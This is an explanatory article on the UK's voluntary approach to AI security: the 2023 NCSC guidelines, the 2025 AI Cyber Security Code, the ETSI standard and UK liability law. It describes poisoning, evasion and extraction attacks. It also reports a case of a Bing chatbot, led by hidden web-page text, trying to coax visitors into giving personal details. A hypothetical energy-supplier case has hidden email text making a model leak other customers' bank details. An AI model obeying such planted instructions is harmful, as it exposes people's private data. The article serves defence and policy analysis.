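# The UK's voluntary approach to AI security: the NCSC guidelines and the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice

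## AI security and the November 2023 guidelines

AI security is the protection of AI systems against people who try to make them misbehave, copy them or access the data inside them. It is a branch of cyber security and is narrower than AI safety, which also covers the harm an AI system can do when nobody is attacking it. Since 2023 the United Kingdom has pursued AI security mainly through documents that firms do not have to follow. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the first, the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, and published it on 27 November 2023 with its American counterpart and agencies from 16 other countries. A voluntary Code of Practice followed in January 2025 and later became the basis of a European standard.

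### How attackers exploit AI systems

Most software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, and attackers look for a mistake in the code or use a stolen password. A machine learning model learns its behaviour from training data and then responds to the text or images people give it. An attacker can therefore manipulate the model through its training data or inputs alone, without finding a bug or breaking into a server. Specialists call this adversarial machine learning, and it takes four main forms.

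Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the model misbehaves. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and let it learn from its conversations. Groups of users sent it abusive messages, Tay began to post racist messages of its own, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model reads, so that it follows them on the attacker's behalf. It works because a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, receives its instructions and the material it is given to read as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The injection is "indirect" when the planted text is in a document or web page. In early 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in a web page. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot read the page in a visitor's browser, it tried to coax the visitor into revealing personal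 details.

Evasion means altering an input so that a classifier mislabels it. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that a few black and white stickers on a stop sign could make an image classifier label it a speed limit sign, without any change to the classifier.

In an extraction attack, an attacker queries a model and uses its answers to copy the model or recover its training data. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues, whose work the NCSC cites, queried models hosted by Amazon and BigML and used the answers to build near-identical copies. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and recovered hundreds of passages of its training text word for word, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

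AI systems still face older cyber security threats. The NSA (2023), the American signals intelligence agency, which co-authored the Guidelines, advised readers to use them in addition to established cyber security practice.

### Five kinds of rule

Governments and standards bodies have five main ways of telling firms what to do about such attacks. In practice, these methods differ in what happens to a firm that ignores them.

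| Kind of rule | What happens to a firm that ignores it |
|---|---|
| Guidance | Nothing directly. It is official advice. |
| Code of practice | Nothing directly if the code is voluntary, like the AI code of 2025. Some other UK codes have a footing in statute, and a court can take a breach of one into account. |
| Technical standard | The firm cannot claim to conform, and may lose customers who require conformity in their contracts. |
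| Statutory duty | A regulator can investigate and fine it. The maximum is £17 million under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, the basis of the UK's binding cyber security rules for essential services and some digital ones (the NIS regime). |
| Liability | People harmed by its product or its carelessness can sue for compensation. |

A rule's effect can change even if its wording stays the same. For example, Parliament can make a voluntary standard compulsory by law, and a judge deciding whether a firm was careless can consider guidance the firm disregarded. The Guidelines belong in the top row.

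### The agencies and the policy behind the Guidelines

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. It advises government, business and the public on cyber security and cannot fine anyone. Its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a ministry the UK government created in 2023, was responsible for AI policy.

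DSIT had set out its general approach to AI regulation eight months before the Guidelines appeared. In its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 29 March 2023, ministers told Parliament that they did not intend to introduce new AI legislation at first. They set out five principles, including "safety, security and robustness", for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors. The principles had no statutory basis, and there was no new AI regulator. Ministers argued that rigid legal requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder for government to respond as the technology changed.

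Ministers expected to place a duty on regulators later to "have due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the principles worked without it. The duty would not have applied to the firms that build AI. In the meantime, DSIT promised to promote voluntary guidance and technical standards, and the Guidelines fitted that approach.

The immediate occasion for the Guidelines was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where governments signed a declaration about the most advanced, or "frontier", models. According to Claire W, an NCSC policy official, in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, the summit also stressed that developers should build security in from the start. The Guidelines cover more than frontier models. CISA (2023) announced that they applied to all types of AI system. The text covers every kind of machine learning, including the kinds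 used in chatbots and bank fraud detection, but not systems that follow hand-written rules.

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT soon after he became prime minister in July 2026. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Cyber security moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*. AI security involves both policy areas, and Grace Carter of the software company Elastic asked in the same article whether they could stay coordinated. There was some continuity of personnel, as The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) reported that the cyber security minister, Liz Lloyd, had received a post in the department that took over cyber security.

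### The four stages

The core of the Guidelines is 17 short entries, which the NCSC and its partners grouped under four stages of a system's life. Most entries describe what a well-run provider does, using the second person and the present tense ("You document", "You apply", "You release"). A provider here is any organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

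**Secure design.** The provider first checks that the task needs AI. It then works out who might attack the system and how a compromise would affect users, the organisation and wider society, and it records its reasoning. A firm that wants to use another company's model checks that company's security. It also scans the model and runs it in isolation, as it would any untrusted code, because a model file can carry hidden commands that take over the computer loading it. If the system can take actions, such as amending files or sending output to other systems, the designers restrict those actions. They make the safest settings the default and require users to opt in to riskier features. The choice of model also affects security, because simple models are easier to interpret and audit than large ones, though large ones may perform better.

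**Secure development.** Much of this stage is record-keeping of a kind software firms already know. The guidelines ask providers to hold suppliers to the standards they apply to other software, and to have alternatives ready for critical systems in case a supplier falls short. Providers should also track and protect their models, data, prompts and logs, and be able to restore a known good version after an attack. Their documentation should cover the sources of the training data and the model's purpose, limits and possible failures. The agencies also ask providers to manage "technical debt", the shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. They expected AI developers to have a lot of it because development cycles were fast and there were few settled protocols.

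In the section on secure deployment, the agencies deal directly with model extraction. An attacker can steal a model by obtaining its weights, the numbers that training produces, or can reconstruct it through queries. Providers should therefore control access to the model files and monitor the query interface for attempts to extract confidential information. They should also publish cryptographic hashes of the files, which work like fingerprints, so that customers can check that nobody has altered them. They should prepare for incidents with trained responders and offline backups, and give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. They should release a system only after security testing, including red teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

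**Secure operation and maintenance.** After release, the provider measures the system's outputs to detect both sudden changes and slow drift. It logs inputs as far as privacy law allows, so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. Updates install automatically by default. A change to the data or a prompt can change how the whole system behaves, so the provider tests each major update as a new version and may let customers try it early. It also permits outside researchers to look for vulnerabilities and report them.

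The guidelines cover the four attacks unevenly. One entry deals largely with extraction. The agencies recommend checking incoming data, recording its source and hashing datasets to protect against poisoning. Hashes reveal later tampering but cannot show that the data was bad when the developer collected it. The agencies also mention training on hostile examples and detecting suspicious inputs as defences against evasion. Prompt injection is named only once, in the introduction, as an example of an attack. Nobody had a reliable defence against it in 2023, and the measures that bear on it are general: limits on what the system can do, guardrails on its output, and logs.

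### Why the provider carries the risk

The agencies took their three priorities from earlier joint advice on ordinary software, first published in April 2023 and expanded that October. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview* contains the expanded text. Under the first priority, a manufacturer takes ownership of its customers' security and judges itself by how secure they are rather than by its own effort. The second, "radical transparency and accountability", includes publishing complete and accurate notices of vulnerabilities in the manufacturer's products. The third concerns leadership, because senior executives are needed to put security ahead of new features and speed to market.

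The agencies objected that software manufacturers had long shipped products, fixed flaws discovered later, and left customers to install the fixes at their own expense. They wanted to move that burden to the manufacturer, who can remove a whole class of flaw at once. They compared security features to seatbelts, which come with every new car at no extra charge. They conceded that the approach might raise development costs and that smaller firms might struggle with it, but they expected manufacturers to save on maintenance in the long run.

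The argument is stronger for AI because, according to the NCSC and its partners, users of an AI system do not typically have enough "visibility and/or expertise" to understand or address its risks. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool cannot search the training data for poisoned examples, but the company that trained the model at least has the data. The provider should therefore put protections in place where it can, and tell customers which risks remain and how to use the system safely. Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, also said that individual users should not have to carry the burden of risk alone (quoted in Tech Wire Asia, 2023).

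Many providers are also customers. The agencies aimed the Guidelines primarily at firms that build on models hosted by an organisation or reached through an external interface. These firms are responsible to their own customers for security but can see little of the underlying model. They can question or change their supplier. Otherwise, they rely on it to accept the same responsibility, but the Guidelines do not require it to.

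### What endorsement meant

Agencies from 18 countries, including every member of the G7, "co-sealed" the text, meaning they put their names to it as joint publishers. This placed no legal duty on them or on any company. The Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2023) described the agreement as non-binding, with mostly general recommendations, and as one of a series of government initiatives on AI, "few of which carry teeth". Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, valued the endorsement, telling Reuters it was the first time so many countries had affirmed that AI should not just be about "cool features" and getting to market quickly.

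Accounts of who signed differ, mostly depending on whether the writer counted the UK and the US separately. The title page lists the NCSC, CISA and 21 partners, which makes 23 bodies. They come from 18 countries, since the US supplied three and Estonia, Japan and Poland two each. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) gives both totals correctly. The NCSC's press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, refers to "17 other countries", meaning other than the UK, but its list of signatories omits Poland's digital ministry and so has only 22 names. The law firm Akin Gump's *United States, UK, and others Unveil International Agreement* (2023) also gives 18 countries, counting the US, the UK and 16 others. Tech Wire Asia's count of "Britain and 18 other nations", in addition to the US, is two too many.

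Companies played a smaller part than some reports suggested. Computer Weekly's *NCSC publishes landmark guidelines on AI cyber security* named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the endorsers. The Guidelines acknowledge Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others as contributors, but do not mention Amazon. In the Computer Weekly article, Paul Brucciani of the security company WithSecure pointed out that the EU was absent, though six member states had joined individually. China, which had signed the Bletchley declaration, was also absent.

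### Reception

SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) described the Guidelines as "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security precepts, and called the 20-page document the "barest of outlines" of what a technology manager would need. The reviewer still thought it a useful read, especially for training newcomers. The agencies expressly put tests of fairness out of scope, although an industry executive quoted in the article wrongly praised the Guidelines for tackling bias in models. Reuters noted other omissions, including which uses of AI are appropriate and how developers gather their data.

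The guidelines were familiar partly because the agencies deliberately aligned them with existing guidance on software development, and the NCSC kept much of the technical detail in a separate document, *Machine learning principles*. The agencies' stated aim was modest, to help developers "make informed decisions" about security at each stage. Brucciani also saw a practical advantage in guidelines, because they need no legislation and are quick to produce.

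The Guidelines contain no test of compliance, a more serious problem that the early reviews mostly overlooked. Under the Guidelines, providers should apply "appropriate" controls, checks and restrictions, but each provider decides what is appropriate. There is no certification and no register of firms that have adopted the advice, so customers cannot easily tell whether a firm that claims to follow it actually does.

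The Guidelines could still acquire some legal weight indirectly. American laws often require "reasonable" security without defining it. In *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised AI developers to compare their practices with the Guidelines because regulators might use them as a baseline. This was a prediction about American law, made soon after the Guidelines were published, and the firm did not identify any regulator that had used them this way.

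Claire W wrote that the NCSC and CISA would review the Guidelines regularly and wanted to hear how organisations had put them into practice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's (2023) web copy still gives 27 November 2023 as the date of its last update. *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that CISA had since lost roughly a third of its staff. In October, CISA set out a strategy with a year-long schedule for reviewing its capabilities, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The UK government carried the work forward in a separate document, the 2025 Code, and its *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists the Guidelines among its references.

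## The 2025 Code of Practice and the ETSI standard

The Guidelines left each provider to decide what was appropriate. In May 2024 DSIT proposed a more definite code, with numbered requirements that each applied to a particular kind of organisation. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* described a "two-part intervention". The government would first publish a voluntary code for the UK, then submit it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body with members in more than 60 countries, as the basis for a global standard.

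DSIT expected the two documents to work through the market. Many firms adopting AI did not know what security to ask for, and they would be able to use a published baseline to decide. Testing companies could check products against it, and developers could advertise that they met it. DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a lot of influence there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast.

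### The research behind the Code

DSIT had commissioned several studies to support its case. For DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), IFF Research interviewed 350 businesses by telephone in January and February 2024. Of these, 239 were using AI and 111 planned to. Among the users, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI, 40% had some and 13% were unsure. Firms that had such practices, or intended to, were often vague about them, with 29% unable to describe them and 27% mentioning firewalls. When IFF asked all 350 businesses whether they expected AI companies to build in any specific security features, 39% said no and 33% were unsure.

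These figures describe the firms interviewed, not British business as a whole. IFF completed interviews with 3% of the businesses it called, oversampled medium and large firms, and did not weight the results. Among firms without AI-specific practices or plans for them, 14% explained that they did not use AI for anything sensitive, and 10% that their general security covered it. The answers about built-in features support a code more strongly, because customers who expect no particular features put little pressure on suppliers.

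A separate risk assessment found vulnerabilities at every stage of an AI system's life. Of the 22 attacks it listed, only a few were real incidents and the rest were demonstrations, so the evidence was stronger on how attackers could exploit AI than on how often they did. The security company Mindgard reviewed 67 publications and extracted 45 distinct recommendations, which DSIT used to link its draft to existing advice.

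### What respondents said and what DSIT changed

The consultation ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and drew 123 responses, according to DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025). Organisations sent 68% of them, including some trade bodies answering for their members. The individuals were mostly security and IT professionals (44%) or academics (20%). Of the 72 organisations that gave the location of their headquarters, 54% were in the UK and 26% in North America.

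Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% agreed with the two-part approach, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know. Support for the 12 draft principles ranged from 83% to 90%. A minister described respondents as "overwhelmingly supportive" in a written statement to Parliament. However, the respondents were self-selected and were judging a proposal, so their support is not evidence that a voluntary code changes what firms do.

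Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately. DSIT cited the 80% support in reply to both groups.

Of the 107 respondents who answered a question about whether the draft had enough detail, 45% thought it did and 32% thought it did not. DSIT wrongly called the 45% a majority, and left most of the requested detail out of the Code to avoid making it prescriptive. It commissioned a separate implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos of the software company Kainos. The UK government published the guide alongside the Code, with scenarios and examples of how to meet each provision. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new Code* (2025) describes one scenario, a small organisation whose language model helps with legal research and gives advice on pest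 control.

Cost was another concern. Of 65 organisations, 62% expected the requirements to have financial implications, but very few supplied figures. DSIT said it believed good security cost less than a successful attack, but gave no figures for either. It rejected requests to cover ethics and bias because those topics fell outside AI security.

DSIT published the final Code on 31 January 2025. It had strengthened some provisions and weakened others.

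| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Code, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Updating staff training | At least every six months | Regularly |
| Logging | "Should" log all inputs and outputs | "Shall" log system and user actions |
| Cryptographic hashes of model components | "Should" document them | "Shall" release them |
| Restoring a known good version after an attack | "Shall" | "Should" |
| Red teaming | "Should" | Not mentioned |
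| Safeguards on a model's output that do not themselves rely on AI | "Shall" | Replaced by provisions on human oversight |
| Disposal of data and models | No principle | New principle 13 |

DSIT dropped red teaming after respondents objected that the testing provisions were too detailed and that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. It rewrote the principle that contained the output safeguards because some respondents had misunderstood it and others found it burdensome.

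### Who the Code addresses

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives duties to three groups. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. System operators deploy one in their own infrastructure or, under contract, for clients. Data custodians control who may use an AI system's data and keep that data intact. The draft called this last group "data controllers", a term that already has a different meaning in data protection law. One organisation can have several roles. For example, a bank that trains its own fraud detector and then uses it is both developer and operator.

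The Code is meant to protect two further groups, end-users and "affected entities". End-users are employees and UK consumers who use an AI system, and they have one duty, to help protect sensitive data from unauthorised access. DSIT added "affected entities" after the consultation to cover people and technologies that AI affects even though they don't use it, but the published definition confusingly describes them as "not directly affected".

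The Code does not cover academics who build systems only for research, with no plan to deploy them. In most cases, it also does not cover companies that sell models or components but neither develop nor deploy them. DSIT referred these sellers to its separate codes on software and cyber governance. A company that resells a poisoned model would therefore probably have no duties under the AI Code, although a developer or operator would have to assess the model's risks before using it. Open-source developers are in scope, but DSIT acknowledged that some provisions suit them less well.

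### "Shall" in a voluntary code

The Code contains 72 provisions under 13 principles. Of these provisions, 49 include a "shall", which marks a requirement, and 23 have only a "should", which marks a recommendation. DSIT took this wording from standards bodies.

No firm has to adopt the Code, but DSIT said in its consultation response that those who seek to follow it are "expected to at least adhere to all the shall requirements". A firm that ignores a "shall" requirement breaks no law, but it cannot honestly claim to comply with the Code. A provision becomes binding if a customer copies it into a contract or Parliament copies it into a law.

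Some provisions use both "shall" and "should". A firm that works with an external provider "shall undertake a due diligence assessment" of it and "should" ensure that the provider follows the Code. The firm can therefore comply while using a provider that does not follow the Code, as long as it has assessed that provider.

### The 13 principles

The first four principles concern design. Organisations must train staff about AI threats (principle 1). Before creating a system, they must record what it is for and what could go wrong, and must limit its access to other systems (principle 2). They must then analyse the threats in more detail and manage the risks, and developers must tell operators about any threat they cannot resolve (principle 3). Principle 4, on human responsibility, consists mostly of recommendations. Designers "should" make human oversight possible, but if a firm relies on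 oversight to reduce a risk, it "shall" build technical measures to support it.

Principles 5 to 9 cover development and account for 31 of the 72 provisions. Firms must keep an inventory of their models, data and other assets (principle 5). They must also secure their infrastructure and publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities (principle 6). An operator that chooses a poorly documented or insecure model must justify the choice in writing and share the explanation with end-users (principle 7). Developers must document where they obtained public training data, because poisoned data will probably be discovered only after training (principle 8). Developers must test a system before releasing it, and operators must test it before deploying it (principle 9). They "should use independent security testers", but a firm that does all its own testing still complies.

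Only the tenth principle covers deployment, and it is mainly about communication. Operators must explain the system's limitations to end-users and tell them how it will use and store their data. The Code recommends helping people after a security incident but does not require it.

The requirements are weakest in maintenance, where only three of eight provisions contain a "shall". Developers must supply security updates "where possible" (principle 11). Operators must log what the system and its users do, but they only "should" analyse the logs for signs of an attack (principle 12). An operator could therefore comply without ever reading its logs, even though it would need to read them regularly to detect an attack in progress.

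At the end of a system's life, developers and operators must involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details (principle 13). The same principle applies when they transfer a model or its training data to someone else.

### An example: the assistant that leaks records

Suppose an energy supplier answers customers' emails with a language model hosted by another company. The model can search the customer database and send replies. An attacker emails a complaint containing white text on a white background, which instructs the model to look up other customers and include their addresses and bank details in its reply. The model does so. DSIT named this attack, called indirect prompt injection, in the Code's introduction as a reason for having a separate AI code, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it by name.

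The model company is a developer and the energy supplier is a system operator. The supplier is arguably a developer too if it wrote the software that connects the model to its email and database, since the definition includes anyone who creates an AI system. These are the provisions that matter most:

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Evidence they could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | Model company | Test the model's security before release | Test reports |
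| 3.2 | Model company, then supplier | Pass on warnings about threats the developer cannot resolve | Dated notices to the supplier and to end-users |
| 9.4.1 ("should") | Model company | Check that outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system | Evaluation results |
| 2.7 | Supplier | Investigate the model company | Due diligence report |
| 2.6 | Supplier, and the developer of the assistant | Give the assistant only the access it needs | Access settings and a risk assessment |
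| 9.2 | Supplier | Test the assistant before deployment | Test plan and results |
| 12.1 | Supplier | Log system and user actions | Logs of the email, the database search and the reply |

Provision 2.6 would have done the most to prevent the leak. An assistant answering one customer needs only that customer's record. If the supplier had limited each search to the sender's account, the hidden instruction would have retrieved nothing about anyone else. The output safeguards that DSIT removed from the draft could also have helped. For example, a simple filter could have blocked any reply containing another customer's account number.

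The model company's compliance is harder to judge. Under provision 2.2, developers and operators must ensure that systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". On a literal reading, any successful attack would show a breach. But in provision 3.4 DSIT accepted that AI systems will remain riskier than other systems even with controls in place. The model company could argue that it tested the model, found no complete defence against prompt injection and warned the supplier, as provision 3.2 required. Most of the remaining work would then fall to the supplier, which is hard to reconcile with the Guidelines because they put the burden on the provider.

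The Code gives the customers whose details leaked no right to compensation or to see any of the evidence in the table, and no regulator enforces it. They would need to rely on data protection law or sue for negligence. In a negligence claim, they could cite the Code as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. The supplier, however, could sue for breach of contract if its contract required the model company to follow the Code.

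### From the Code to a European Standard

ETSI's committee on securing AI turned the Code into a technical specification in less than three months. It published TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in April 2025 with the same 13 principles and 72 provisions as the Code. The implementation guide became the basis of a technical report, TR 104 128, which gives examples and explanations but sets no requirements.

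An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification on its own, but a European Standard needs a vote of national standards bodies. ETSI put the text through that procedure from 8 September to 8 December 2025. The bodies approved it, and ETSI published it in December as EN 304 223, the second version of its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

The provisions in EN 304 223 are almost word for word those of the Code, and ETSI did not upgrade a single "should" to a "shall". Most of the changes are in the surrounding text:

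- ETSI explained how the roles correspond to those in the EU's AI Act. Developers can be "providers" under the Act, and system operators can be "deployers". Lewis Silkin had already drawn the same comparison for the UK Code.
- System operators now include organisations responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance.
- DSIT's table of who is in scope has gone, along with its exclusion of companies that only sell AI. Such a company still does not fit the definition of a developer or an operator.
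- In the April specification, ETSI had listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying the text, including guides by Google and Cisco. In the European Standard they are background reading, so a firm can conform without them.

ETSI left some traces of the original. The definition of end-users still refers to expectations in "the voluntary Code".

DSIT had promised to update the Code to match ETSI's text. A year after the Code appeared, the trade association techUK still expected the update "soon" (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*). The delay matters little while the provisions are nearly identical, but the texts could diverge later because ETSI can revise its standard without the UK government's consent. ETSI (2026) also announced a further report, TR 104 159, on applying the principles to generative AI. Its planned subjects include deepfakes, misinformation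 and copyright, which go well beyond AI security.

### What the standard binds anyone to

A European Standard places duties on national standards bodies. They had until 30 September 2026 to publish EN 304 223 as a national standard or endorse it, and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. Firms do not have to follow EN 304 223 unless a contract or law requires it.

Some European Standards also help firms show that they have obeyed EU law. The European Commission asks a standards body to write a standard to support a particular law, then lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets a listed standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers.

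EN 304 223 does not appear to give this presumption for any EU law. ETSI's foreword mentions neither a law that the standard supports nor a request from the Commission. The Estonian standards catalogue lists "None" under directives or regulations for the national version, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attacks, but a company could not rely on EN 304 223 alone to prove that its system does.

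ETSI also published the standard without an agreed way to test conformity. It referred readers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on assessing AI systems, but techUK reported in January 2026 that the specification was still in development. Such a specification would give assessors a common method but would not create a certificate. DSIT had considered a certification scheme in 2024 and decided against it, arguing that industry should lead and that countries should first agree on the requirements. ETSI did not mention a certificate when it announced the standard. A firm can declare that it conforms or pay an outside assessor to check, but without a common method, two assessors could disagree about how much access the energy supplier's assistant needed.

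## Why the UK chose codes rather than liability

Liability for insecure AI would give firms a financial reason to prevent attacks, because they would have to compensate the victims. DSIT published several reasons for choosing a voluntary code, but none of its papers on the Code compares this approach with liability.

### The reasons ministers gave

In its 2024 consultation, DSIT listed seven other measures it had considered. Five were forms of guidance, information or publicity, one was a certification scheme and one was regulation. Liability was not on the list and came up only as a reason for rejecting one of the seven, a guide that AI developers would complete to tell customers how they had secured a product. Officials thought the guide would burden firms and "could have brought about potential liability concerns". They did not discuss whether liability might make firms more careful.

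DSIT said it postponed regulation because it wanted to understand the evidence more fully and wanted other countries to agree on a baseline first. It also judged every option by whether that option would weaken incentives for research or keep new firms out of the market.

According to DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security* (2025), 64% of the 98 respondents who answered agreed with its analysis of the alternatives and 20% did not. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in his written statement, DSIT's *The Government response to the Call for Views on the cyber security*, that he hoped the documents would also "kickstart economic growth and innovation". Ministers also promised legislation to place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful models.

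The 2023 white paper addressed liability for AI in general. Ministers thought it was too soon to decide how to divide legal responsibility among the firms in an AI supply chain.

The UK government made its fullest case for codes in *Government response to the call for views on software resilience and security* (2024), which concerns ordinary software. Ministers argued that alternatives to regulation were more flexible in a fast-changing field. They said they would consider regulating if "softer policy levers" proved insufficient, and that in the meantime customers would use contracts to hold suppliers to account. Yet 90% of those who answered a question about regulating software vendors thought regulation would be somewhat or very effective. Several respondents reported that suppliers had failed to meet security standards written into their contracts, and some said buyers had little leverage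 because a few suppliers dominated the market.

The result was another voluntary code, the *Software Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government launched on 7 May 2025. It has 14 principles for firms that sell software to businesses. The government asks firms that use the code to fill in a survey, which will provide little information about other firms.

### The reasons others infer

Commentators have suggested other influences, including industry opposition, though none has shown that they decided the matter. According to The Record's *Software companies must be held liable for British economic security, say MPs*, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against liability, arguing that it would stifle innovation. Even a voluntary code met resistance, with techUK (2024) reporting that most members who contributed to its response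 saw no need for a new national code on AI security.

American policy may also have influenced the UK. The Biden administration had shown some interest in software liability, but President Trump issued an order scrapping a rule that required the government's software suppliers to attest that their products were secure. The order came after the AI Code, so it can help explain only why the UK has kept to its approach since then.

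Others see the codes as a possible first step towards law. techUK asked DSIT how it would measure uptake and decide whether to regulate. It also warned that the move from voluntary code to regulation could be slow, citing internet-connected devices as an example.

### The precedent of connected devices

In October 2018 the UK government published a voluntary code for consumer devices such as smart speakers, cameras and baby monitors. Many models had the same default password on every unit, so an attacker who learned one password could take over thousands of devices. The first three of the code's 13 guidelines called for an end to such passwords, a public way to report security flaws, and regular software updates.

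ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. It later did the same with the AI Code.

Uptake of the code was poor. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, checked each year whether device makers gave researchers a public way to report flaws. About 10% did in 2018, and about 19% in 2020. In May 2019, seven months after publishing the code, ministers consulted on legislation and said that many products still had significant shortcomings.

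Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and its security rules took effect on 29 April 2024. Ministers made only part of the code compulsory. Manufacturers may not use universal default passwords, and they must publish a contact for reporting flaws and state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. Importers and distributors also have duties, as Slaughter and May's *Cyber update* points out. The Office for Product Safety and Standards can order a recall or fine a firm up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

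Turning the code into enforceable rules took five and a half years. techUK put it at about eight, presumably counting the policy work before 2018.

As with connected devices, customers can rarely judge the security of the AI they are buying, but AI would be harder to regulate. Anyone can check whether a camera has a unique password, but whether an AI assistant has only the access it needs depends on what it is for. Devices also pass through importers and shops that a British regulator can inspect, whereas a foreign company can offer a model over the internet. Ministers could still begin with the parts of the AI Code that are easy to check, such as publishing a policy on reporting vulnerabilities and releasing cryptographic hashes of model components.

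They would also need evidence. The Foundation could measure uptake by looking at manufacturers' websites, but compliance with most of the AI Code can be seen only from inside a firm.

### What a victim can claim today

A victim's rights depend heavily on the kind of harm. In one hypothetical case, an attacker puts stickers on a road sign, a car's driver-assistance system misreads it, and the car crashes and injures a passenger. In another, the energy supplier's assistant described earlier leaks a customer's bank details.

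Under the product liability rules in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product must compensate people for death, personal injury and damage of more than £275 to private property. The claimant does not have to prove that the producer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect.

The injured passenger may have a claim because the AI was part of a car. The energy customer has none, because the Act does not cover purely financial loss or a loss of privacy, and because software alone probably isn't a "product". The second reason comes from a statement on AI harms that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published on 7 July 2026. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the group's view is that strict liability, meaning liability without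 fault, typically applies only when AI is embedded in a tangible product. The statement does not bind judges, but courts have widely cited the group's earlier work, according to Whittaker in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* gives a CD-ROM as an example of a tangible product, so the Act could cover a faulty program on a disc but not the same program as a download.

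A producer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This would be of little use to an AI company if the attack was well known, as prompt injection is. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions before suppliers could screen blood for it. The High Court rejected the defence because doctors already knew of the risk. An AI company could still argue that its product was not defective, since later judgments allow courts to consider whether a producer could have avoided the risk.

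To succeed in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the damage. Negligence covers software, but courts rarely award compensation for purely financial loss unless the defendant assumed responsibility to the claimant, as a professional adviser does. They are also reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate wrongdoing, such as the attack in an AI security case.

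In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a customer sued the owner of Currys after hackers obtained his personal data. The High Court struck out his negligence claim, partly because data protection law already set out the company's duties. The energy customer would therefore do better to rely on data protection law, which allows compensation for financial loss and distress.

Claims against the company that made the model are harder still. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain. Prompt injection is foreseeable, so this would not rule out every claim. But the victim would still have to show that the developer owed them a duty.

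The energy supplier's contract claim against the model company depends on the terms they agreed. The model company may promise little in its standard terms and cap what it pays. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions must be reasonable. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives consumers stronger protection. For example, digital content they pay for must be of satisfactory quality, and the seller cannot contract out of this. The customer whose details leaked probably has no contract with the model company.

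Some people harmed by AI have no claim against anyone. The Law Gazette described one such "liability gap", which arises when the firm using the AI acted reasonably.

### The Code as evidence of reasonable care

A court could probably treat the Code or EN 304 223 as evidence of what a careful firm would do. In *Ward v The Ritz Hotel* (1992), a guest fell over a balcony railing that was lower than the height recommended in the relevant British Standard. The standard was not legally binding, but the Court of Appeal gave it considerable weight as a record of professional opinion on sensible precautions, and the guest won.

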